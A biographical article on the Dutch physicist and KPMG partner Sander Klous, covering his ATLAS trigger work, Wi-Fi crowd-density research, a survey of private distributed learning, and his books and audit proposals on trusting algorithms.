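# Sander Klous: from particle physics to KPMG and algorithm assurance

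## Engineer and physicist: the LHCb and ATLAS experiments, 1996 to 2010

Sander Klous, born in Zaandam in 1973, is a Dutch engineer and particle physicist who moved from experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to the accounting and advisory firm KPMG, where he set up a team of data scientists. He has been a professor at the University of Amsterdam since 2014. He has held its chair in AI for Auditing since 1 May 2024, according to his entry in the university's register of professors, *prof. dr. S. Klous, 1973*. Outside physics, he is known for two books on data and trust, and for proposing with a colleague in 2018 that auditors give assurance on algorithms as they do on annual accounts. Assurance is an independent professional's stated opinion on whether something, such as a set of accounts, meets agreed criteria.

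Before that, he worked on instruments and computing for particle physics for about fourteen years. Much of this work was on systems that had to permanently discard nearly all their data within seconds.

### Training and thesis

Klous started in mechanical engineering. The University of Amsterdam's *Sander Klous*, a profile based on an interview, mentions internships in Saudi Arabia and at Nikhef, the Dutch national institute for subatomic physics in Amsterdam, where he designed a cooling component for CERN's accelerator. The curriculum vitae attached to his grant application, *Chasing the Higgs boson with a worldwide distributed trigger system* (2006), gives more exact dates. From January 1996 to September 1997 he worked full-time at Nikhef as an engineer on cryogenics and control systems. In September 1997 he completed a degree in control system design at the Hogeschool Arnhem and the University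 of Hertfordshire, graduating cum laude in Arnhem. He then worked part-time at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam as an engineer on vacuum and data acquisition systems, and earned a physics degree there in February 2000. He stayed for a doctorate, which he received on 31 May 2005.

Klous did his doctoral work for LHCb, one of the large experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which two beams of protons collide. LHCb studies how matter and antimatter differ. Cosmologists generally assume that the universe once held equal amounts of both, yet only matter seems to be left. The decays of B-mesons, short-lived particles that contain a bottom quark, may partly explain why. His thesis, *LHCb* (Klous, 2005), covers topics from the hardware that would detect these particles to the analysis of their decays.

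The hardware was the vertex detector, the part of LHCb closest to the collisions. A B-meson flies a few millimetres before it decays, so the tracks of the particles it leaves behind do not point back to the collision. The silicon sensors have to sit very near the beams to measure that offset. *The LHCb vertex detector* (Klous, 2005) gave the distance as 8 millimetres. The beams need an opening of 30 millimetres while the operators fill the ring, so the sensors must slide out and back in. They sit in their own vacuum behind an aluminium foil a quarter of a millimetre thick, and a pressure difference of more than about 15 millibar could bend the foil permanently. The thesis therefore ends with an appendix that explains, valve by valve, how to pump out both sides together.

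The Beetle chip reads signals from the sensors through 128 channels. Bunches of protons cross every 25 nanoseconds, so the pulse from one crossing has to fade enough not to be mistaken for part of the next. Klous tested a prototype board with 16 early Beetles in a particle beam at CERN. The pulses rose in about 23.5 nanoseconds and had fallen to about 36 per cent of their peak height 25 nanoseconds after the peak. The measurements also showed that charge trapped in an amplifier circuit carried about 30 per cent of a signal over into the next read-out, a fault the designers removed in a later version. According to his curriculum vitae, LHCb chose the Beetle over a rival chip in January 2003, after these tests.

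Klous used "the computing challenge" to mean the roughly 3 petabytes of data a year that LHCb would keep even after selection, more than any one laboratory could store and process. Physicists responded with the grid, a network that pools the computers of many institutes. In practice, only experts could use it, and only with programs written specially for it. Klous, who had spent three months with Miron Livny's distributed computing group at the University of Wisconsin, combined existing tools so that an ordinary program could run on distant machines as if they were local. He tested this by running simulation software from BaBar, an experiment at Stanford, on a European test grid. Starting the program remotely took as much computing time as simulating 70 events, less than one per cent of a typical run of 10,000.

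The thesis ends with a trial analysis of simulated data. Klous chose a decay of the Bs-meson into two lighter particles, the J/ψ and the φ, for which the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, predicts only a very small difference between matter and antimatter. A large difference would point to unknown physics. Selecting these decays requires cut-offs on mass, momentum and other quantities, and because these quantities are correlated, the best cut-off for one depends on the others. Klous wrote an algorithm that searched every combination of cut-offs. With five quantities and twenty steps for each, it searched 3.2 million combinations, and it processed 100,000 events in about 45 minutes on a single computer. Other LHCb doctoral students adopted the algorithm.

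His selection kept about 10 per cent of the decays he wanted, with a purity of 85 to 97 per cent. He had too few simulated background events to tune all the criteria at once, so he tuned them in groups as if the groups were independent, which he acknowledged was incorrect. He had set the key quantity at 0.04, and a simulated year of LHCb data gave an uncertainty of 0.06. One year of data might therefore reveal a large anomaly, but could not distinguish the small predicted value from zero.

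### The ATLAS trigger

In November 2004 Klous joined Nikhef's physics data processing group as a postdoctoral researcher and switched to ATLAS, the largest experiment at the collider. He worked on its trigger system, the hardware and software that select in real time which particle collisions to keep. Each selection applies to an event, the data that the detector records from one crossing of the beams. At full intensity, a crossing would produce 23 proton collisions on average, and the event would take up 1.5 megabytes.

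Klous, Beck and colleagues (2007), in *ATLAS Remote Online Farms*, derived the target from the storage budget. ATLAS could store about 6 petabytes a year and would run for about 20 million seconds a year, which allows 300 megabytes a second, or 200 events. The beams cross 40 million times a second. The trigger closes the gap in stages:

| Stage | Data it uses | Events per second afterwards | Reduction |
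|---|---|---|---|
| Beam crossings | | 40 million | |
| Level 1, custom electronics | Coarse signals from parts of the detector | 75,000 | about 530 times |
| Level 2, a computer cluster | Full detail, but only from regions that level 1 has flagged | about 3,000 | 25 times |
| Event filter, a larger cluster | The complete event | about 200 | 15 times |

Each stage can take more time per event than the previous stage because fewer events reach it. Level 1 has 2.5 microseconds, during which the detector's electronics hold the data in a pipeline, and level 2 has about 10 milliseconds, according to von der Schmitt's slides *Data Streaming Update* (2006). The event filter, with a planned 1,800 machines of eight processor cores each, has about four seconds per event.

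At 1.5 megabytes per event, forty million events a second amount to 60 terabytes a second, and the two hundred a second that the trigger keeps amount to 300 megabytes. The trigger therefore cuts the data by a factor of 200,000. The 60-terabyte figure also appears in Klous's university profile as the amount that "the accelerator produces". This is imprecise, because the data come from the detector, and no cable ever carries 60 terabytes a second. The flow after level 1 is 120 gigabytes a second, according to von der Schmitt's slides.

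### A trigger spread over the world

In January 2006 Klous applied to NWO, the Dutch research council, for a Veni, the first of its three grades of personal grant. He wanted to record a class of collisions that the ATLAS trigger was bad at recognising.

Physicists were still looking for the Higgs boson, the last undetected particle of the Standard Model. Earlier experiments suggested a mass close to the lower limit of 115 GeV, which would make it hard to find. One promising process produces a Higgs boson together with a top quark and a top antiquark. The top quark and antiquark each decay almost immediately into a bottom quark and a W boson, while the Higgs boson usually decays into another pair of bottom quarks. When a W boson produces an electron or a muon, the detector registers a distinctive signal. In about half of the events, however, both W bosons decay into light quarks. These fully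 hadronic events are hard to identify because every quark becomes a jet, a spray of particles, and ordinary background collisions also produce many jets.

There are ways to identify fully hadronic events. A program can use the energies and directions of the jets to calculate the masses of the particles they came from, and four such masses have to fit. The event also contains four bottom quarks, which produce particles that travel a few millimetres before decaying, a clue that LHCb also relies on. But the calculation is slow, and level 2 would let through about a thousand multi-jet events every second, so Klous called the scheme "a nightmare" for the trigger.

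Klous proposed doing the calculation at ten large computing centres around the world, which the collider's experiments were building for later analysis. Together they would have some 10,000 processors for ATLAS, compared with about 1,500 in the event filter beside the detector. The system would accept every multi-jet event automatically and send it straight to the centres over high-speed lines, before storage. He estimated the total traffic at about 10 gigabits a second, and the planned line to each centre could carry 10 to 20. The centres would make the final selection and keep about one event a second. This could double the number of usable events in this channel. *The Higgs Boson on World Tour* (2007), the project's home page at NIKHEF, claimed that a discovery could therefore take half the measuring time.

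Those numbers were optimistic. Doubling requires a program to pick out the difficult half of the events about as well as the easy half, and Klous himself said that ATLAS had so far studied only the easy half. He also estimated that one per cent of the centres' capacity would be enough. That is 100 processors, which at a thousand events a second could spend only a tenth of a second on each event, while the event filter would later allow four seconds. The basic idea was not new either. Korcyl, Beuran and colleagues (2004), in *Network performance measurements as part of feasibility studies*, had already measured networks to study whether the event filter could be placed at distant institutes. Klous added a specific physics problem that needed the extra computers and a plan to find them on the grid.

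He budgeted 308,000 euros over four years. About 179,000 would pay for three quarters of his own time, 49,000 for a half-time software engineer during the first two years, 50,000 for equipment and 30,000 for travel. NWO would contribute at most 140,608 euros, and Nikhef guaranteed the other 167,392. He won the grant, a Veni, which NIKHEF's *Annual Report 2006* (2006) lists among the year's awards. The report describes its purpose as remote triggering for ATLAS using the grid.

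### Remote Online Farms

In April 2007, Klous presented *ATLAS Remote Online Farms* at a workshop in Amsterdam. He now had a dozen co-authors from Europe and North America, including Korcyl, and the plan had become more cautious. The remote computers would begin with calibration events, which are partial records used to tune the detector. NIKHEF's *Trigger modifications to allow connections to remote farms* explains that remote farms could be much larger than the cluster at CERN but would break down more often, so the most valuable data should stay close to the experiment. Complicated physics, such as the fully hadronic Higgs events, might follow later.

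Calibration events were inefficient to transfer because they were small. A computer in the event filter requested one event, waited for it to arrive, and then requested the next. A full event of 1.5 megabytes takes so long to transfer that the pause between requests hardly matters. With a 20-kilobyte event, the pause can last longer than the transfer, leaving the line idle for much of the time. The pause grows with distance. If each request took 20 milliseconds, for example, a single connection would carry only about one megabyte a second, however fast the line.

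Klous and colleagues let each computer open several connections at once, so that some events were under way while it waited for others. They measured the effect on a network with a capacity of one gigabit, or 125 megabytes, a second:

| Parallel connections | 1.5 MB events (MB per second) | 20 kB events (MB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115.4 | 52.8 |
| 2 | 118.3 | 93 |
| 3 | 118.6 | 117.1 |
| 4 | 118.6 | 117.2 |

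Three connections were enough to bring small events up to the speed of large ones. The test confirmed the explanation and the fix, but only on a local network. A line from Geneva to Amsterdam or Alberta would need many more connections, and the paper reports no measurements from such a line. The team also replaced the on/off control of requests, which produced bursts, with one that slowed requests gradually as a computer's buffer filled.

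Klous and colleagues estimated how much spare capacity would be needed to make up for less reliable computers. They assumed that a computer in the CERN cluster would be available more than 99.9 per cent of the time, one in a dedicated remote farm 99 per cent and one on the general grid about 90 per cent. To match the reliability of the CERN cluster, a remote farm would then need about 10 per cent extra capacity and the grid about 100 per cent. They calculated these figures as if failures were independent, but acknowledged that this was wrong because one network fault can cut off a whole site. They wanted every farm to be tested on non-critical work first.

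A harder question was how CERN could trust a selection that somebody else's computer had made. In ordinary analysis other physicists can repeat the work on the same data. A trigger allows this only in part, because it does not store the events it rejects. If a faulty program discards the wrong collisions, nobody can go back and look at them. The same holds for the trigger at CERN, as the paper points out, but a distributed system makes it harder still to trace what happened to the data. (Among the works it cites on this point is a 2002 workshop paper by R. Cavanaugh about ways to "audit" data analyses in high-energy physics.)

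The checks therefore had to come beforehand. Klous and colleagues planned to package the complete event filter software as a virtual machine, a simulated computer that behaves the same on any hardware. Instead of examining hundreds of computers, CERN would validate one copy together with the rest of the trigger and issue it with a digital certificate. A remote site would install that copy and run an automatic series of tests before it could contact the gateway to the ATLAS trigger, which would admit only certified machines run from certified accounts. While the system ran, counters at each step would record how many events arrived and how many the software accepted or rejected. If the totals disagreed, the system would flag the data, and physicists would leave them out of sensitive measurements until someone had explained or corrected the loss. The counters could show that an event was missing,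 but not that the software had wrongly rejected one.

The farms did not reach the Higgs search for which Klous had designed them. In July 2006, according to NIKHEF's *Subprojects*, the changes to the trigger software were almost complete, but the test farm in Amsterdam and its link to CERN had not been built. Performance tests were due that December. The 2007 paper still described a proof of concept and did not settle where a remote farm would store the events it accepted. The last talk listed in NIKHEF's *Presentations* (2007) was in May 2007, and the project's home page last changed in June. When collisions began, there was at first no shortage of computing power. In mid-2010, according to *Highlights from ATLAS* (2010), events were still so few that level 1 did all the selecting, and the later stages ran only for practice and monitoring.

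### Event streaming and the Higgs paper

Event streaming, a related piece of work, did go into service. It sorts events as the trigger accepts them, putting those with jets, for instance, into one set of files and those with muons into another, so that physicists can decide which to analyse first. Klous belonged to the ATLAS study group on streaming in 2006. He was then first author of a technical note, *Routing and Streaming in TDAQ* (Klous, Beck and colleagues, 2007), on how to direct data through the trigger and data acquisition system. The remote farms depended on the same event labels, because the system had to identify a calibration event before sending it to them. Klous (2010) described how ATLAS had implemented, commissioned and monitored streaming.

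ATLAS and CMS, another large experiment at the collider, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. The evidence came mainly from decays into photons and into W and Z bosons, not from the top-quark process in Klous's proposal. The ATLAS paper had about 3,000 authors, including Klous. His university profile gives 3,500, which seems too high because slides by the Oslo physicist Alex Read give 3,000 as typical for ATLAS, from some 180 universities and laboratories. Large collaborations list all qualifying members on each paper, including those who built the detector or its software, so Klous's authorship is credit for contributing to the shared effort, not for the analysis that found the particle. His record in INSPIRE, the main database of particle physics literature, lists 300 papers credited on the same principle, the latest from 2016, two years after he became a professor of big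 data.

Klous contributed several years of work on the trigger and data acquisition system of ATLAS, one of the two experiments that found the Higgs boson. The 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics went to François Englert and Peter Higgs for the theory they had published in 1964, and neither ATLAS nor any of its members received a share. Biographies that mention Klous, the discovery and the prize together give him credit that belongs to others.

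## Data analytics at KPMG and two chairs at the University of Amsterdam

Klous moved from physics to KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, in 2010. KPMG says he began leading its Big Data Analytics team that year, as did the University of Amsterdam when it appointed him professor in 2014. Another KPMG profile credits him with 15 years of work on projects at CERN, which is consistent with his starting at Nikhef in January 1996 and leaving for KPMG in 2010.

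He founded the team and became its managing director. By 2016 he was a partner in the firm. He ran data and analytics in the Netherlands and was in charge worldwide of the advanced analyses that KPMG did for companies and of the technology behind them.

### Physicists in an accounting firm

In *Bijna mijn hele team komt van Nikhef* ("Almost my whole team comes from Nikhef", 2016), Schenk asked Klous what he had brought with him from physics. Klous mentioned separating useful information from noise in fast streams of data, but talked mostly about working habits. He said that at ATLAS, which had thousands of members, people learned to do research in an almost industrial way. They had to meet high standards and explain their work to others, and an experiment of that size could function only if everyone kept thinking about effectiveness. He had not seen this to the same degree anywhere else,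 including in business. About 15 of the 20 people in his team therefore came from Nikhef.

KPMG (2016) describes some of the team's projects in an article on predictive analytics. The team developed the KPMG Affinity Index to show shopping centres which combination of shops attracts the most visitors. Another project concerned tram and bus maintenance. Klous estimated that mechanics misdiagnosed faults about 70 per cent of the time, which wasted their hours and took vehicles out of service needlessly. He thought the transport company could save a great deal by automating part of the diagnosis and spotting common faults early.

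Klous was most enthusiastic about what he called confined systems, in which somebody can control the main variables or at least limit their number. For example, data could show which shopping streets were about to become popular. He did not think data could show when a new technology would take off, because too many outside influences, such as the economy, affect what people do. He advised companies to try several things at once and continue with whatever worked.

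### The first chair and the stadium

From 1 May 2014 to 30 April 2024, Klous was professor of Big Data Ecosystems for Business and Society in the University of Amsterdam's Faculty of Science. The university's register lists the post as an unpaid full professorship with an unnamed sponsor. His task was to study how business and society could get the most out of data analysis. That meant building systems that could process large amounts of data while meeting people's wishes for privacy and convenience.

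One of his subjects was tipping points, such as panic in a crowd, where a small change pushes a system from one stable state into another. He told Schenk that his group had developed a sensor system much like the detectors at CERN, but for detecting people. The group worked in the Amsterdam ArenA, a football stadium now called the Johan Cruijff ArenA. A stadium is a confined system with known reference points. When one side scores, part of the crowd is happy and part is not, so researchers can work out how each mood shows up in camera and Wi-Fi data. KPMG's article suggested that predicting panic in a stadium should be possible within five years, by 2021.

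In 2019, Klous's group published *Detecting high indoor crowd density with Wi-Fi localization* (Georgievska, Rutten and colleagues, 2019), with Klous as principal investigator. The study measured how tightly people were packed, a major factor in crowd disasters such as the one at the Love Parade in Duisburg in 2010. Cameras work poorly for this purpose because concerts are dark and people in a dense crowd block one another from view, so the researchers used the visitors' phones instead.

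They collected their data at Sensation, a dance event in July 2015 with more than 30,000 visitors. Thirty Wi-Fi access points in the stadium picked up signals with 28,847 different MAC addresses, the codes that identify devices on a network. A signal's strength gives a rough distance from the phone to the access point, and distances to three access points should be enough to locate the phone.

In practice, bodies and other obstacles distort the signals. The distances often fit two places equally well, typically about 20 metres apart, so a stationary phone seems to jump back and forth. Phones also transmit irregularly. At the busiest access point, half of the gaps between signals lasted longer than 33 seconds. In 2014, Apple had also begun making its phones change their MAC address while searching for a network, so the system could count one phone several times.

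The researchers dealt with the jumping by giving up on locating individuals. They needed only the number of people in each part of the stadium, so a phone that could be in either of two places could count as half a phone in each. For every phone they took the N positions (xᵢ, yᵢ) estimated over the previous 40 seconds, spread each position out into a bell curve K as wide as its uncertainty σ, and averaged the curves:

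f(x, y) = (1/N) Σ K(x − xᵢ, σxᵢ) · K(y − yᵢ, σyᵢ)

The sum of f over all phones is the density of the crowd at that point, and adding up the density over an area gives the number of people in it. If a phone stopped transmitting, the system kept its last known curve for a while, up to five time windows in a dense crowd. The researchers left out phones with changing addresses and corrected for them afterwards. There was about one such address for every five fixed ones throughout the night. They made no similar correction for visitors who had no phone or had switched off its Wi-Fi.

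The errors for individual phones should largely cancel out in a big crowd, as long as people do not all move together. But friends stay together, so Georgievska and colleagues proved that the method still works when people come in groups. If there are n phones and no group is larger than γ, the variance of the share of phones in any area is at most (1 + γ(γ − 1))/n, which shrinks as the crowd grows. For 30,000 phones and groups of four, this bound still allows a standard deviation of about two percentage points, or some 600 people, while a dangerous spot may be only a few metres across. The true error should be much smaller, because the proof assumes the worst about how friends move, but its size has to be measured in a test.

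Testing was difficult because crowds become dangerous above four people per square metre, and researchers cannot safely pack thousands of volunteers that tightly. Instead, they simulated crowds of 2,000 to 64,000 people on the pitch, with jumps and gaps like those in the Sensation data, and compared the estimated and true numbers of people in a four-by-four-metre square. The estimates were good for dense crowds and worse for sparse ones.

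To check the method against a real crowd, they used videos that visitors had posted online. They found four usable moments in the last 15 minutes of the event and counted people by clicking on each head. The area was a triangle of 112.5 square metres near the main exit (the paper also gives 122.5, but half of a 15-metre square is 112.5). People were already leaving by then, so the test covered only a thinning crowd. The evidence that the method works at dangerous densities comes entirely from simulations, which used the same estimates of error as the method. They planned a version that could run during an event but had not yet built it.

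Visitors did not have to do anything to take part, which made the method practical but also meant that the system tracked people who had not signed up for it. To protect them, the system scrambled each MAC address on receipt and passed the result to a third party, which scrambled it again, so no single party had enough information to recover the original.

Later papers from the group studied how people move through the stadium and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, how that movement relates to the spread of infection. *Modelling the dynamic relationship between spread of infection and observed crowd movement* (Rutten, Lees and colleagues, 2022) compared a football match between Ajax and Feyenoord with a dance event featuring the DJ Armin van Buuren. The stadium by then had nearly 600 access points, but few phones transmitted steadily enough to follow for a whole evening. Filtering left 362 phones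 for the match and 1,048 for the dance event.

At both events people alternated between staying in one place and moving. At the dance event most stops were short but a few were very long, and their lengths followed a power law with an exponent of 1.89, up to a limit set by the length of the evening. The positions were accurate only to about 10 metres, too coarse to tell who had been standing close to whom, so Rutten and colleagues built the movement patterns into a simulation of 1,000 people. They set the probability of catching the disease after spending time t near an infectious person at 1 − e^(−μt), where μ is higher for diseases that spread more easily.

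When the crowd sat still together, as at a football match, there was a burst of infections that soon died down because each infectious person ran out of neighbours to infect. When the crowd moved freely, the outcome depended on μ. If infection required long contact, people who stopped now and then spread the disease more than people who kept moving. If infection happened quickly, constant movement was worse because it brought each person into contact with more people. A ban on walking around would therefore help against some diseases more than others. Neither this study nor the one from 2019 detected panic.

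### Trusted analytics and private data

Klous also researched how society can keep confidence in the results of data analysis, which he called trusted analytics. His example was how a driver can know that a navigation system gives the fastest route, and not one that passes the petrol station that sponsors the map. He told Schenk that he met the same kind of question in his work at KPMG, and he returns to it in his books and in his proposal for auditing algorithms.

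People may also object to an analysis because of what happens to their data. Several hospitals might want to train an AI model on all their patients' records without sharing those records with one another. *Private and Secure Distributed Deep Learning* (Allaart, Amiri and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods for doing this. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, usually on large amounts of data. Klous was the last of the seven authors, who also included researchers with posts at a hospital, Philips and the airline KLM. The survey appeared in the December 2024 issue of *ACM Computing Surveys*, though the university dates it to 2025.

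Allaart and colleagues divided the field into two main arrangements. In collaborative learning, the participants send their data in protected form to a central server, which trains a single model. In distributed learning, the data stay where they are. The most common version is federated learning, in which each participant trains its own copy of the model and sends only the resulting parameters to a coordinator. The coordinator combines them and sends the result back, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving. Klous's plan for ATLAS, by contrast, was to send data to distant computers.

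Even if the data never leave their source, a model trained on them can reveal information about them. Models tend to make predictions with higher confidence for examples in their training data, so an attacker who runs a patient's record through the model may be able to work out whether that patient was in the data. If the model was trained only on people with a certain illness, this reveals the patient's diagnosis. Other attacks reconstruct parts of the training data or uncover general facts about them, such as which groups are over-represented.

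The survey therefore treats security and privacy as separate problems. Security means keeping unauthorised people away from the data, the model and the messages between participants, mainly by cryptography. With secure multiparty computation, several parties can calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data without decrypting them, but it can be very slow. Privacy concerns what can be learned from the model itself. The main protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the outcome. A system needs both, because encrypting the messages does not prevent information from leaking through the finished model.

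Earlier surveys had mostly covered one arrangement or one type of protection. This survey was meant to help people choose among the arrangements and types of protection, depending on how their data are divided and whether they can use a central server.

His University of Amsterdam page, *Prof. dr. S. (Sander) Klous*, also lists several papers on simulating fraud, including studies of Ponzi schemes and bitcoin market manipulation. These were closer to the work of auditors, the subject of his next chair.

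### AI for Auditing

Klous took up the chair in AI for Auditing the day after his first chair ended, and moved from the Faculty of Science to the Faculty of Economics and Business. The register lists the new post as a full professorship, with no mention of a sponsor or unpaid status. He remained a partner at KPMG.

He is also scientific director of AI4FinTech, a research programme on financial technology run by the university's faculties of economics and business, science, and law. In January 2025 KPMG agreed to give the programme 100,000 euros a year for five years, according to the University of Amsterdam's *KPMG and AI4FinTech launch collaboration for AI and accountancy research* (2025). The money helps pay for research on using AI in audits and on auditing AI itself. KPMG also contributes practical knowledge, and the findings will be public. Klous holds senior positions at both KPMG and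 the programme it funds.

He leads this research with Drona Kandhai, another professor. Kandhai covers financial risks and Klous non-financial ones, according to *Een langzaam ontluikende liefde* ("A slowly budding love") by Wielaard (2025), who co-wrote Klous's books. Klous saw good opportunities for AI in checking what companies report about the environment, society and their own governance. A statement on human rights takes more interpretation than the figures on a balance sheet. The field is also new. Accountants are still working out how to make such information reliable, so nobody has to replace an old system first.

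Over more than a century, accountants have developed a standard or procedure for almost everything in financial auditing. Klous and his KPMG colleague Marcel Boersma argued that this makes any change hard. Boersma needed a few years to get one fairly simple use of AI onto the list of approved audit procedures, partly because he had to show that it worked and was not biased. Klous expected AI to enter the profession in small steps that people would hardly notice until they looked back ten years later. He did not mind the exaggerated promises about AI, because he thought they stimulate the imagination. He said Amsterdam would never have built its north-south metro line if everyone had known the real cost at the start.

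At the end of 2025, Klous told Bruins (2025), in *AI maakt het accountantsberoep alleen maar aantrekkelijker* ("AI only makes the accountancy profession more attractive"), that what firms can do in five years depends 80 per cent on how fast large organisations can change the way they work, and not on technology. He compared big accounting firms and their equally big clients to oil tankers that have to change course together. He expected the work to shift step by step and the profession to still be recognisable in five years.

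The 80 per cent is a rough personal estimate. Boersma's experience supports it, and Gera Hamer of Deloitte, a rival firm, also told Bruins that culture matters more than technology. But Wielaard, writing early in 2025, described AI as a brilliant trainee that needed a lot of supervision, and said companies' data were often in poor order. Better models would need less supervision, so technology may count for more than Klous thought. The smaller firm De Jong & Laan expected AI to cut some jobs from forty hours to eight or sixteen. That is compatible with Klous's view, because he thought innovations often start in smaller firms and take time to reach the top of the market, where reputation counts.

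His practical advice was to divide the work more finely. KPMG breaks up a large task, such as writing the letter in which an auditor reports weaknesses to a company's management, into hundreds of small activities. It can automate some of them and leave the others to people. Klous thought firms would then have to organise around skills instead of traditional job titles. He was not worried that junior staff would fail to learn the trade if AI did the basic work, because their seniors knew the process and the juniors would bring a feel for the technology that the seniors lacked.

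He also expected human contact to become more valuable. Now that people can no longer tell synthetic images and voices from real ones, clients want to look their accountant in the eye. He said shaking hands is more or less the only way left to know that someone is real.

### The inaugural lecture

Klous gave his inaugural lecture on 8 April 2026, almost two years after taking up the chair. The University of Amsterdam announced it as *The Architecture of a Workable Symbiosis between Science, Industry and Government*, but the published text is titled *From scientific results to business impact — and back again*. He was still professor of AI for Auditing when he gave the lecture, and in August 2026 KPMG's website still named him as leader of its analytics team.

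The lecture, *From scientific results to business impact — and back again* (Klous, 2026), addressed the problem of slow organisations from the researcher's side. Klous called the friction between neat academic models and large organisations "Institutional Rub". With examples from healthcare and the Dutch tax administration, he argued that innovations often fail because they do not fit the way people work. Researchers usually leave that problem until the end. He wanted them to make putting a solution into practice the first stage of research, and to use whatever goes wrong to improve the model.

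Following Klous's advice carries a risk, because an organisation may resist a model for reasons unrelated to whether the model is right. Boersma's wait for approval, for example, may have reflected audit procedures as much as his software. Researchers who follow the advice have to distinguish this kind of resistance from faults in the model.

For AI, he proposed applying the idea through "micro-agents", small automated helpers, in workflows that people can trace step by step. This resembles how KPMG divides its audit tasks, with the added aim that someone can hold the system to account afterwards.

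## Two books on data and society, and his public role

Klous wrote two books for general readers with Nart Wielaard, a business writer who had been a chartered accountant and a journalist. In *Wij zijn Big Data* (2014), they defended the growing use of data. *Vertrouwen in de slimme samenleving* (2017) is more about how people can trust the systems that use data.

### *We are Big Data*

The Dutch publisher Business Contact published the first book, *Wij zijn Big Data*, in 2014, and Atlantis Press published the English edition, *We are Big Data*, in 2016. Klous and Wielaard used "Big Data" as an umbrella term for the opportunities and threats created by new ways of handling data. They thought the word "big" was misleading, because many new services depend on combining data cleverly rather than on having a lot of it. The Dutch edition gives the example of Google Now, a phone assistant. If a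 user has a four o'clock appointment in the town of Zaltbommel and an overhead railway line breaks, the assistant combines the two facts and advises leaving early.

Klous's work in physics had given him another reason to combine sources. In *We are Big Data* (Klous, 2014), the slides for a talk on the book, he distinguished two kinds of error. If measurements scatter randomly around the true value, taking more from the same source will average the errors out. If something pushes them all in one direction, more data from that source will repeat the error, so the analyst needs a different source. His examples of the second kind were tidal effects in Lake Geneva and the high-speed train that runs near CERN.

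*Wij zijn Big Data* argues mainly that data will inevitably play a larger role in society, and that this need not be a threat if people lay a responsible foundation for it. In a preview of the book, Klous and Wielaard wrote that people drive this growth themselves because they do not want to give up the convenience, and that data analysis has always been part of society and now increasingly develops on its own. They therefore considered this growth inevitable and resistance pointless. They thought people should worry less about where to limit the use of data, and the loss of privacy that comes with it, and more about how to shape that use. They compared data to nuclear fusion, which can supply energy or destroy cities.

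The argument from convenience works well for navigation and music streaming, which people choose to use, but it is weaker when an authority makes the choice for them. Klous and Wielaard (2016) open *We are Big Data* with police forces that use software to decide which streets need extra attention. In an experiment in Kent, England, the software correctly predicted the location of a crime in 8.5 per cent of cases, while experienced professionals managed no more than 5 per cent. In Los Angeles the figures were 6 and 3 per cent. More than nine in ten of the software's predictions were therefore wrong. The claim that such software also reduces crime came from PredPol, a company that sells it.

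Another example was the parole board in Baltimore, which used risk profiles to estimate how likely prisoners were to commit murder or be murdered after their release. The score determined how closely the authorities supervised them. Klous and Wielaard acknowledged that safety could outweigh privacy in such cases, and wanted authorities to show the public how they reach their decisions. But a prisoner with a wrong score also needs a way to contest it.

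Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, co-author of a well-known book on big data, wrote the foreword. He argued that data analysis often reveals what is happening but not why, and that this is often good enough. In one project from Klous's slides, it was not enough. A bank in Taiwan wanted to win back customers who had stopped using their credit cards. The algorithm put one group at the top of the list because 40 per cent of them started using their cards again, compared with 16 per cent overall. The KPMG team found that these people used their cards only once a year, to pay for insurance. The bank would have spent money on winning back customers who would have returned anyway.

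The slides also include projects with a clearer public benefit. In a trial for the Dutch road authorities, two data scientists combined readings from 24,000 measuring points along 6,000 kilometres of road with weather radar and tweets to predict traffic. Klous presented the trial as proof that the method was technically feasible, but gave no accuracy figures. For the inauguration of King Willem-Alexander in 2013, his team used mobile phone data and tweets to map where the crowds were and what mood they were in. His university group collected its Wi-Fi data at the dance event two years later.

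### What the first book asks for

Klous and Wielaard set four conditions for a good information society:

- new mechanisms that use data to encourage people to live more sustainably
- a public discussion of the ethics of data analysis
- education that prepares children for a world full of data
- new forms of oversight, because it is dangerous to leave analysis to computers if nobody understands the conclusions

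The first condition draws on mechanism design, a branch of economics that Klous included in his talk. It is the study of rules under which people who pursue their own interests still produce a result that is good for everyone. Klous and Wielaard even called sustainability essentially an information problem. This seems too simple, since people often knowingly do harmful things, but incentives could help with that too.

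They wanted companies to focus on the value of data for society instead of only using it to sell more. Schools and universities would have to take on a different role. Citizens would use transparency as a weapon and, according to that chapter's subtitle, can force change without legislation. Lawmakers are not powerless, according to the next chapter, on how systems determine behaviour.

Klous's own material suggests that citizens would need more help than this. In *Data changes the information society* (2015), an interview with the Dutch business school TIAS, he cited research showing that 80 per cent of Dutch people had never heard of big data, and people cannot demand openness about something they do not know exists. His slide on secretive smart televisions refers to a blogger who discovered that LG sets were logging the names of files on USB sticks. But it also refers to a press release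 from the Dutch data protection authority, which has legal powers and dealt with a second problem.

### *Building Trust in a Smart Society*

Klous ended his 2014 talk with a slide that read "Maybe trust is overrated". His second book with Wielaard, which Business Contact published in November 2017, was about trust. Infinite Ideas published the English edition, *Building Trust in a Smart Society*, on 10 December 2018, according to Blackwell's. Biographies that call the book *Trust in a Smart Society* are translating the Dutch title.

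People let algorithms guide them because it is easy, and rarely ask whether the algorithms are any good. Wielaard (2017) writes in *Wie controleert het algoritme?* ("Who checks the algorithm?") that a patient whose doctor relies on an algorithm for a diagnosis wants to know that the algorithm is sound. The book groups the risks into three kinds: an algorithm may not do what it should, it may learn the wrong things, or its users may apply it wrongly.

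Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her criticism of harmful algorithms, described a bad case in her foreword to *Vertrouwen in de slimme samenleving* (2017). American schools used a formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test scores. It performed hardly better than rolling a die, yet schools used versions of it to dismiss teachers or refuse them permanent posts. When a head teacher asked for an explanation, she was told that it was mathematics and she would not understand it. Good teachers, who could easily find other work, left. O'Neil listed four checks that could have prevented this:

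1. Make sure that the data are clean, sufficient and suitable.
2. Test whether small changes in the assumptions change the results.
3. Compare some of the scores with an independent, high-quality assessment of the same teachers.
4. Find out whether the system achieves its purpose, in this case better teaching.

Nobody had carried out any of them.

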